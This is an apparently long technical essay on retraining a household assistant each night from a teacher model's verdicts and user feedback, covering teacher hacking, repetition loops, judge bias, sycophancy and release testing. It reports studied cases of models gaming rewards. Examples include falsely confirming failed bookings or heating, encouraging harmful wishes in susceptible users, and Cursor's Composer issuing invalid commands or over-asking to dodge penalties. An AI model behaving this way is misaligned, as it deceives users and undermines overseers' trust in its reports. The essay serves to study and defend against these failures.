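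While the system waits for feedback, the student may repeat a mistake. If a shopping assistant waits 30 days to see whether the user returns an item, it could order the wrong size several times before it learns anything. The system should therefore count a clear complaint immediately, but wait to count thanks for something the user can't yet check. If the teacher accepts a lesson and the user returns the product a week later, the developer should delete the lesson from the log and train a new adapter without it.

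## Learning what the teacher approves instead of what the user wants

Suppose the heating controller is offline when the user says "it's freezing, warm it up". If the student replies "The heating isn't responding", the user will probably groan. If it replies "All done, enjoy your cosy evening!", the user will probably say "thanks" and still be cold an hour later. A teacher that relies on the conversation will label the false confirmation good and the honest report bad.

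When the teacher's approval becomes the target, training pushes the student towards whatever behaviour earns approval, including replies it used to give only rarely. A teacher that misjudges 5% of today's entries may misjudge many more of next month's, because the student will be producing more of the kinds of entry that the teacher gets wrong.

The harm depends on the size of the teacher's errors. If each score is the reply's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, then on average only half of the top-scoring reply's apparent advantage is real. If the errors' standard deviation is three times that of the values, only a tenth is real. The teacher makes small errors when judging dimmed lights, because the log records the brightness. It makes larger errors when judging cheerful confirmations, so a student trained to score highly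 will gain more undeserved points from them.

Researchers call this reward hacking when the target is a model that gives scores. The equivalent in distillation is teacher hacking, where the student imitates an imperfect teacher more closely while getting worse at the real goal.

### An experiment with a known right answer

Nobody can measure exactly how far a household's student is from what the user wants. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, got around this by letting a third model define the right answer. They borrowed the idea from a 2023 study of reward models by Gao and colleagues, and proceeded in three steps:

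1. A model called the oracle answered real prompts. By definition, its answers were ideal.
2. The researchers trained a teacher on the oracle's answers, which made it a good but imperfect copy.
3. They trained a smaller student to match the teacher's token probabilities.

They then tracked the student's distance from the teacher, which training was meant to reduce, and its distance from the oracle, which was the distance that mattered. In the main test, the student learned to summarise news articles by training for up to 50 passes on one fixed set of teacher answers. Its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose while its distance from the teacher kept falling, which is the pattern that identifies teacher hacking.

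The rise didn't occur when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every batch, or within the first one to three passes over the fixed set. The hacking got worse when Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of answers the same but drew them from half or a fifth of the prompts. Collecting two or three answers for every prompt reduced it.

A developer can look for a warning sign of hacking without an oracle. When the student trained on fresh answers, its distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. When it trained on the fixed set, the distance left that line as the hacking began.

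Three passes over one night's lessons should therefore be fairly safe. But replay and monthly rebuilds reuse the same labels many times, and a household log has little variety. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) warns that collecting a teacher's token probabilities once and reusing them makes its mistakes persist. Its method first trains the student on problems the teacher solved, then measures how this changes the probability of the student's attempts at problems the teacher failed. Those changes determine how much each attempt counts in later training. The method raised scores on mathematics and programming by up to 2.7 points.

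Fresh answers keep the student from learning the quirks of one sample, but not from learning the teacher's consistent biases. Tiapkin and colleagues mention the simplest case of teacher hacking, in which the student starts out closer to the truth than its teacher. This can easily happen in a house after a month of corrections has trained the student on what this user means by "cosy". A teacher that reflects only what most people like would then pull the student back towards the average user, however many new examples it generates.

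### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines call the reverse KL divergence used in on-policy distillation "unhackable", meaning that a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable by the teacher's standards. A reward model can give a high score to nonsense that would never occur in ordinary use, whereas in distillation the student has to match the probabilities of a competent model.

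The guarantee covers only agreement with the teacher. Reverse KL is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student that reached zero would also copy the teacher's mistakes about this user.

There is also a problem while the student still differs from the teacher, as a small model always will to some degree. The teacher rates each token given everything the student has written so far, including its mistakes. Suppose a student writes an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens and differs from the teacher by 0.05 per token, or 50 in total. Another student starts repeating a sentence, which adds 10 to its total. After that, the teacher also gives the repetition a high probability, so the difference falls to 0.0004 per token and the total over 1,000 tokens is only 10.4. By this measure the looping student is much closer to the teacher, although the teacher would almost never have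 started the loop.

In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw such loops develop while training models on mathematics. The share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and in one case the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Sixteen repetitions made the divergence between the student and the teacher 63 times smaller. When the researchers gave the teacher the start of a student's loop, it continued the loop in 93% of cases.

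*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how different a student can become from the teacher it is trained to match. The table gives the paper's results for a 4-billion-weight teacher and a 1.7-billion-weight student on competition mathematics.

| Model | Correct answers | Responses that hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
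| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss fell smoothly, as it did with another pair of models whose student improved from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition. The difference was already visible before training, in how the teachers rated the student's early responses. The successful pair's teacher rated correct and concise ones higher, while the other teacher rated long, repetitive ones higher, though it almost never wrote that way itself. A developer therefore has to check how a teacher rates the student's answers as well as how good its own answers are.

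Other studies of on-policy distillation also found that a teacher's ratings can be unreliable. According to *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable after text that the student often writes but the teacher rarely would. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. On some tasks, teachers rated the incorrect solution higher more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size reduced this by only a few percentage points. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing teacher was the least effective at training a small student.

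"Unhackable" is therefore accurate only when the student matches the teacher exactly, and even then only by the teacher's standards. A six-token lighting command leaves little room for loops, so a bigger concern for a household is a teacher that associates "cosy" with the wrong lighting. Loops are a greater risk when the student writes long plans.

Both groups reduced the damage. Cui and colleagues left out responses that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Yu and colleagues concentrated on tokens where the two models disagreed. Training on only the 20% of tokens where the models differed most raised accuracy from 6.87% to 14.58%, compared with 7.18% for training on only the 60% where they agreed most. Their full method, which also trains the student on tokens it rarely tries, reached 20.20% and cut the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. These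 results cast some doubt on OpenClaw-RL's rule of keeping the hint with the most overlap, since the student may learn little where the models already agree.

### Style, family and length

Teachers that give verdicts have weaknesses too, including that style can influence their judgment. A command such as "Lights to 30%" leaves no room for style, but what the student says afterwards does, as do summaries and emails.

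Language models tend to prefer their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight showed this preference, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, differences in answer quality can't explain the gap. Revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, so the preference probably came from familiar style or reasoning, not deliberate favouritism.

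A model's preference for its own text extends to text from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, with no model judging its own text. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from other judges. Judges also assigned about twice the probability to each token of same-family text. Accounting for this familiarity in the paper's statistical model removed 61% of the effect, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. Not all models show self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost none in two older Claude models, and a bias against its own text in Llama 3 8B.

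A student can become part of a model's family through training. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured students trained on data from the judge's own model, and that the bias was stronger for small students and on subjective questions. A nightly loop has all of these features. If the teacher writes corrected replies, the student picks up its style, and the teacher may then approve more replies because they resemble its own. The approval rate would rise even if the user noticed no improvement.

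Answers also get undeserved approval for being long. In Ansari and colleagues' rankings, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Part of that gain may be deserved, since longer answers may contain more useful information and the doctors' review wasn't finished. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested length more directly by adding harmless, generic padding. The measured bias was 0.547 for a model with 1.7 billion weights and about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models. Padding would probably affect a frontier teacher's judgments less, but a student that trains against that teacher every night has many chances to learn what still gets approval.

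Agreeableness can be even worse. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models check feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. In the notation of the earlier sections, a is about 0.96 and b is at least 0.75. If the student model succeeded 20% of the time, only about 24% of the lessons from a teacher with these rates would be right.

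### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass a trait to a student through examples that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning* by Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported the original experiments on this effect. In one, a model told to love cats continued lists of random numbers. The researchers kept only the numbers and trained a second model on them. After this training, the second model was more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect didn't appear when the two models came from different base models.

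Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning also depends heavily on how the student trains. The effect was strongest at certain LoRA ranks and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also required similar prompts in training and in use. In the test of a preference for wolves, for example, the student mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training at rank 32, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

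The nightly loop meets many of the conditions for this effect, which Nief and colleagues call fragile. The user adapter is usually a LoRA adapter, and the student starts from much the same instructions every day. A household that wants token probabilities also usually needs a teacher from the student's own model family, possibly with the same base model. However, the number experiments used 10,000 examples, and a house produces only about 40 commands a day.

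The teacher may be able to pass a trait to the student without writing anything. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) shows that a biased judge can transmit traits by choosing between two responses, which gives the student only one bit per example. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. Training on the scores moved the student's preference towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one.

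Removing the teacher's prose from the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the student learns only the judgement it was meant to learn. A preference for wolves would be harmless in a household model, and nobody has shown that a teacher's preferences about room temperature spread this way. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's is an easy precaution for a household that needs only verdicts and corrected actions.

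### When the target is the user's approval

Training directly on the user's thanks, without a teacher, creates a similar problem, because users can approve of things that are bad for them or that they misunderstand. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

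OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

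Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The case shows that a model can please users in a trial and still behave badly. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update included several changes.

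In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of feedback by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' ratings. They used KTO, the method described earlier for separate good and bad examples. In one test, the model was supposed to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to talk the user out of travelling or to say that the booking had succeeded, like the false heating confirmation at the start of this section.

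In another test, users asked a therapy chatbot to support harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these wishes. The chatbot still learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and encourage them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly detected the change.

Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to give exploitable feedback, so the experiments don't show how common the problem would be in practice. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

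When the researchers let their models reason before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A nightly teacher should therefore not treat the student's explanation as strong evidence that an action was right.

### Why one user can be an easier target

A model that serves many people has to identify the ones susceptible to flattery before it can get more thanks by flattering them. Suppose flattery gets thanks from susceptible users 90% of the time and from others 20% of the time, while an honest reply gets thanks from 50% of susceptible users and 80% of others. If 2% of users are susceptible, flattering everyone gets thanks about 21% of the time, while being honest with everyone gets thanks about 79% of the time.

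With a user adapter, every example comes from the same person. If that person is susceptible, flattery earns thanks 90% of the time and honesty 50%, and no other users' reactions offset the difference. The student can learn to flatter just by repeating what worked, without identifying anyone or forming a plan, and this would look exactly like successful personalisation. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to be worse with a separate adapter for each user, but they didn't test this.

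The weak point could be something ordinary about the user. They may be too tired after ten at night to check anything, so false confirmations draw no complaints then. Or they may dislike admitting mistakes and reward the assistant for agreeing that they must have set Saturday's alarm correctly. A teacher that keeps written hypotheses about the user could record "responds well to reassurance" as a preference and reward the student for acting on it.

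The risk is lower in a household where the student can only operate lights and heating, because persuasion is of little use for those tasks. A few dozen commands a day also give the student far fewer chances to learn than the thousands of conversations in the simulations. The risk grows when the student gives advice, makes purchases or reports on its own work.

### Several judges

Asking more than one teacher is an obvious remedy, but as the section on judging explained, extra votes add little when the judges share their mistakes. If n judges have errors with correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as

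n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for panels made up of one Qwen3 model. Five such judges are worth about 1.04 independent ones. For MiniMax panels, with correlations of 0.664 to 0.706, five are worth about 1.3.

Mixing model families should help more, because it also dilutes each family's preference for its own style. Awuni and colleagues found that the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. But many families share some biases. Ansari and colleagues used eight judges from just four companies' model families, and longer answers did better with the panel as a whole.

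When judges accept too many failures, a veto works better than a majority vote. If four judges each accept 96% of successes and 75% of failures, and one rejection excludes a lesson, the panel would accept 85% of successes and 32% of failures. For the student that succeeds 20% of the time, the share of accepted lessons that are correct would rise from 24% with one judge to 40% with the panel. This assumes the judges' errors are independent, so a real panel would gain less. *Beyond Consensus* also found that a veto by a minority of judges beat majority voting but couldn't make up for how rarely each judge rejected anything.

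The paper got better results by correcting for the judges' bias with a small set of human labels, which let it estimate the overall share of good outputs to within 1.2 percentage points. A household could similarly ask the user to check a few dozen old entries. This would show roughly how many lessons were wrong, but not which ones.

### Judging the outcome instead of the wording

When the teacher judges whether the heating command worked, the system can give it the request, the command and the temperature an hour later, but leave out the student's reply, so the teacher can't reward a cheerful tone. Ordinary software can then check the reply against the device record and mark "All done" as false if the controller was offline.

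Clearer instructions are a weaker substitute. Giving Ansari and colleagues' judges five written criteria barely reduced their bias toward their own answers, from 1.26 places to 1.22.

*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) points out that in ordinary on-policy distillation for agents, the teacher rates each token without information about how the task ends. The system therefore has to supply the outcome, either as a separate reward or in the teacher's prompt.

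Checking for one kind of bad behaviour can also push the student towards another. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to steer users away from booking at all. A check for false statements won't detect this steering. A check for completed bookings would, but it would also penalise honest advice against a bad trip. Mixing in general safety examples didn't solve the problem either. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful, although it scored better on safety tests.

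### Limiting how far the student moves

The KL penalty from the section on training keeps the student close to a reference copy, so it limits how far the student can go in exploiting the teacher. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each action the probability

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(score(a) / β)

Suppose the false confirmation scores 0.3 more than the honest reply and starts with a probability of 5%. With β = 1, its odds rise by a factor of 1.35, which brings the probability to about 7%. With β = 0.1, they rise twentyfold, and the probability reaches 51%.

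The penalty applies equally to deserved and undeserved points. The probability of an honest improvement that scored 0.3 more would also rise only from 5% to 7% at β = 1. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't prevent the collapse into repetition, and the stronger anchors described in the section on drift also prevented much of the useful learning.

In a nightly loop, the choice of reference matters as much as the strength of the penalty. If the developer uses yesterday's student as the reference, the penalty limits each night's change but not the total. Ten nights at β = 1 can each multiply the odds of a false confirmation by 1.35, which raises its probability to 51%, the same as one round at β = 0.1. A fixed reference keeps it at 7% as long as the scores stay the same. The developer could keep the fixed reference for how the student reports its work,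 which the user has little reason to want changed, and use a weaker penalty for settings such as brightness, which the user can see and correct.

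## Deciding whether a retrained model may replace the old one

Every morning, the system must choose whether to load yesterday's student model or the one that finished training overnight. The teacher model already judges actions overnight and could compare the two, but the new student was trained on those judgments, so its remaining failures will tend to be ones the teacher accepts.

Suppose yesterday's student succeeds on 80% of requests, and the teacher approves 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures, or 74% of its attempts overall. The new student succeeds on only 75%, but it has learned to report "All done" when a command fails, so the teacher approves 60% of its failures. Its approval rate is 0.9 × 75% + 0.6 × 25%, or about 83%. If the household relied only on the teacher's approval rate, it would replace the better student with the worse one.

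The decision to release a retrained model needs some evidence that didn't come from the teacher. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that a model that cheats in simulated training "simply posts a higher score", because nothing beyond the benchmark contradicts it.

### The release check

A household system could run this check:

1. Before any training, set aside test tasks, and never use them or rewordings of them as lessons.
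2. Run the new student on these tasks in a simulated house, where a program checks the resulting device settings.
3. Compare the results, task by task, with yesterday's student and with a fixed reference version, such as the one from March.
4. Load the new student if it passes. If it fails, keep yesterday's for another day.
5. Have the user review a small random sample of what the student does in real use.
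6. Keep the old adapters, so that going back takes seconds.

For "make it cosy", the program might require lights between 20% and 40% and an unchanged thermostat. These limits come from the user's corrections, so they don't depend on the teacher's output. A few tasks need a stricter rule. If the new student sets a test alarm for the wrong day and the old one didn't, the system should reject the new student for that single error, without a statistical test.

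Keeping test tasks out of training is hard because one person's requests repeat. If the log contains "make it cosy" forty times, a test with the same words, room and starting temperature mostly measures memory. The test should change those details and check whether the student still leaves the heating alone. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses a similar mistake, in which an old snapshot of the company's own code got into the training data and gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, the company's coding test.

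The simulated house also has to look real. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models sometimes detect that an environment is fake and behave differently in it. A student with under a billion weights probably won't reason about whether the house is real, but it could still respond to an artificial pattern, such as every light starting at exactly 100%. Copying the starting conditions from real log entries avoids such patterns.

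### What fifty tasks can detect

If a student succeeds with probability p on each of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a student model's true success rate is p = 0.8 and it is tested on n = 50 tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is 5.7 percentage points, so it could easily score 72% or 88%.

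Comparing two students on separate sets of tasks is worse, because both scores are noisy. The standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 8.3 points for students at 80% and 75%. The weaker student has about a 30% chance of scoring at least as well as the stronger one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this five-point fall, with a 5% risk of a false warning, the developer would need about 860 tasks for each student.

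A test of fifty tasks may also provide less information than fifty independent tasks would. If it has ten requests in five wordings each, a student that misunderstands one wording of a request will often misunderstand the other four. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the test is only about as informative as 17 independent tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, not individual paraphrases, when estimating the noise. It also cites work by Messing, who found that the standard errors reported for typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

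Luck also tends to inflate the winning score when a developer trains several candidates and picks the one that scores highest. If five candidates each have a true success rate of 80% and their scores vary independently, the highest score will average nearly 87%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. A simpler precaution is to retest the winner on tasks not used to choose it.

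### Giving both students the same tasks

The easiest improvement is to give both students the same tasks and look at where their results differ. Suppose that on 100 tasks, both succeed on 73, both fail on 18, only the old student succeeds on seven, and only the new one succeeds on two. The scores are 80% and 75%, as before, but both students got the same result on 91 of the tasks, so the difficulty of those tasks no longer adds noise to the comparison.

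*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula for the paired standard error:

SD_d / √N

where SD_d is the standard deviation of the differences on individual tasks, here −1, 0 or +1. In the example it comes to 3.0 points, compared with 5.9 for separate sets of 100 tasks. Pairing is therefore worth about as much as four times the tasks, and the number needed to detect the five-point fall drops from 860 per student to about 220 shared ones.

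Comparing two models question by question on the same questions reduces the variance of the measured difference between them whenever they tend to find the same questions hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free". It grows as the models' results become more alike, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the paired variance could fall to zero if the results were perfectly correlated. Students trained on consecutive nights agree on nearly everything, so a household should gain more from pairing than someone comparing unrelated models.

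Even so, the 95% interval for the example runs from a fall of 10.8 points to a gain of 0.8. With so few disagreements, counting them directly is safer. If the students were equally good, at least seven of the nine disagreements would favour the old one about 9% of the time, so the result suggests that the new student is worse but doesn't prove it.

As with the teacher, the developer should run the same student twice to see how much variation is normal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test of this kind. It also uses equivalence bounds, which are limits set in advance on how large a change can be and still count as no change.

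Those bounds matter because failing to find a fall doesn't show that there wasn't one. Suppose the household wants to rule out a fall of more than five points, using 50 shared tasks, and the old and new students disagree on 9% of them. The margin of error is about seven points, so the new student would have to score at least two points better than the old one to pass. Many harmless updates would fail this rule, but rejecting only updates with clear falls would let many small falls through. I'd be wary of any claim that a single-night test can avoid both problems.

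### One point a night

Suppose the student's true success rate falls by one percentage point every night, from 80% to 50% over a month, so that no single night looks bad. The table shows roughly how likely a paired test of 50 tasks is to give a warning, if the system warns only when such a lopsided result would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. It assumes that the newer student also succeeds on 2% of tasks that the older one failed.

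| Compared with | True fall | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Last night's student | 1 point | under 1% |
| The student from 5 nights ago | 5 points | 13% |
| The student from 10 nights ago | 10 points | 45% |
| The student from 20 nights ago | 20 points | 90% |
| The student from 30 nights ago | 30 points | 99% |

Under these assumptions, the nightly comparison has about an 80% chance of passing all 30 students. A comparison with the fixed version from the start of the month would almost certainly reveal the fall. With versions a month apart, there would normally be more tasks on which only the older succeeds and more on which only the newer does, which would somewhat lower the figures for the longer gaps.

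This check needs a fixed reference. If the developer replaces the reference every month, a fall of three points a month can go unnoticed for most of a year, so it makes sense to keep the first good version as well. The right answers can still change, so when the user starts wanting the heating on for cosy evenings, the developer should update the test and score both versions again. Otherwise the new student would lose points for learning the new preference.

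### Auditing a random sample

Test tasks can't show how often the teacher misjudges real evenings. To find out, the user has to check some of its verdicts, and which ones they check matters more than how many. If the user reviews only the evenings that ended in a complaint, the sample will contain mostly failures that the teacher already caught. It will leave out the more harmful errors, where the user politely said thanks despite an overheated room and the teacher counted the evening as a success.

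Suppose the student carries out 1,200 commands in a month, and the teacher accepts 900 of them. The system randomly draws 50 of the accepted commands and 30 of the other 300. The user finds five failures among the 50 and 18 among the 30.

| Teacher's verdict | Entries | Failures in the sample | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 5 of 50 | 90 |
| Bad or unclear | 300 | 18 of 30 | 180 |

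Lesson precision is about 90%, but the teacher accepted 90 of the month's estimated 270 failures, so its false-accept rate b is 33%. Reviewing only accepted entries would have been enough to estimate precision but not b. In the same sample, the estimated share of successes that the teacher accepts, a, is 87%, so a/b is about 2.6.

These estimates are rough. Five failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%, which alone would put b between 14% and 52%. Even no failures in 50 would be compatible with a rate of almost 6%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI judge to certify that a failure rate is below a set tolerance, which is the household's problem here.

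Checking 80 entries a month at ten seconds each takes the user about 13 minutes. The system should show what happened, including the thermostat record, but hide the teacher's verdict, which might influence the user's answer. A purely random sample would contain few cosy evenings, so the system can include more of them, provided it picks at random within each kind of request and weights the results by how common each kind is.

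### Predicting the effect of an update at Amazon

An updated component can do better on its own test and still make the whole assistant worse. In Amazon's voice assistants, a language-understanding model turns transcribed speech into an intent, such as playing music, and later components rely on its confidence scores. If an update changes those scores, components tuned to the old scores may respond badly even when the new interpretations are more accurate.

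*Predicting Interaction Quality of Conversational Assistants With Spoken Language Understanding Model Confidences* (Gao, Piovano and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to predict such effects before release. The model takes the transcribed request, the five most likely interpretations and their confidence scores, and predicts whether the user will get an unsatisfactory response. Its training set had 11.5 million requests, which another automatic system had labelled using signs such as interruptions and rephrasing.

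The model caught 81% of the defects in its test set, but only 49% of the requests it flagged were defects. The researchers then ran earlier traffic through an updated language-understanding model and predicted the defect rate for each intent. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the rates Amazon later measured in a live A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Three standard accuracy measures had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.28 with the measured rates.

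This is good evidence against relying on a component's own accuracy score, but weaker evidence that the model's predictions are enough to decide whether to release an update. Some intents are always harder than others, so a model could predict which ones will have high defect rates without predicting whether the update raised or lowered them. The comparison also covers only one A/B test. For a household, the lesson is to test the student together with the software that carries out its commands.

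### Retraining on users' responses at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor, retrains its models on users' behaviour much more often than once a night. (SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build in December 2026, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).) Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions users accept.

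In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Users mainly got fewer unwanted ones, which a report of the acceptance rate alone would have obscured.

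By March 2026, Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson and colleagues report that a full cycle takes about five hours. The system collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version, which Cursor releases only if there are no significant regressions. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

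Composer also learned to exploit its rewards in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the bad reward. The engineers then counted invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the engineers noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

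Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more trouble getting away with cheating when real users are the judges, because each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That holds if somebody is looking at the right measure. Users answered the clarifying questions, and the problem only became visible in a chart of editing rates. A nightly loop that trains on bad verdicts has the same weakness wherever it drops entries from training. If every question to the user is marked "unclear" and dropped, a student can avoid bad verdicts by asking about everything. The release check should therefore also count how often each version asks, does nothing or sends an invalid command.

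Cursor added to this process for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, by inserting written hints at particular points and training the model towards the probabilities that the hints produced, much as OpenClaw-RL does. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes an outer loop, in which user feedback supplies better tests and harder training tasks, and an inner loop that trains on those tasks. A household could copy the outer loop by turning some complaints into test tasks instead of lessons.

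### What one household can't copy

All these systems learn from very large numbers of users. Alexa, for instance, could check every learned rewording against live results every four hours, as Ponnusamy and colleagues describe. One person can't be in both halves of an A/B test, though the house could alternate between two students from day to day. If 10% of the user's replies express dissatisfaction, detecting a relative fall of 3.13% in that rate would take about 112,000 replies for each version, or about 15 years of testing at 40 commands a day.

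| Company practice | In one household |
|---|---|
| A/B test | Detects only very large differences |
| Predictor trained on millions of requests | Has to come from the manufacturer |
| Warnings about rare errors | Most rare errors won't occur often enough to stand out |
| Tracking whether users keep the result | Works for lights and heating, but slowly |
| Fixed tests before release | Work, within the limits of 50 or so tasks |
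| Checks for invalid commands | Work as well as they do for a company |

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe several of these practices for the software around Cursor's models. They track how much of the generated code remains after fixed intervals and use a language model to assess from users' replies whether they are satisfied. They also say they can detect many bugs only at scale. A manufacturer could find such bugs in the shared base model and task adapter by looking across many homes, but mistakes in one user's adapter will show up only in that user's home.

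### Undoing a bad lesson

Loading yesterday's adapter immediately reverses a bad overnight update, but the bad training examples stay in the log, and the next run may train on them again. To remove them, the developer has to know which examples were used to train which student.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Base model, previous adapter and training settings, including the random seed | Rebuilding a version |
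| Every lesson used, including replayed and reworded ones | Finding the students that a lesson affected |
| Teacher version, prompt and the evidence it received | Finding other lessons with the same fault |
| Verdict, reason and any corrected action | Checking the judgement after the teacher is gone |
| Test results and the release decision | Finding the last good version |

Suppose the developer rewrote the teacher's prompt on June 3, and an audit on June 20 shows that the teacher counts "thanks, that's kind" as approval under the new prompt. The records show which lessons came from this prompt. The household loads the adapter from June 2, a corrected teacher rejudges the affected entries, and the training program builds a new adapter from the remaining lessons.

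Lessons from after June 3 need rechecking even if their verdicts were right, because the log from those weeks contains too many overheated evenings. The corrected actions from those evenings are still useful, but their proportions no longer match what the user asked for.

Keeping all this makes the user's privacy harder to protect. If the user asks the household system to forget an evening, the developer has to delete the entry, its rewordings, any test task based on it and any old adapters trained on it, and then rebuild the current adapter.
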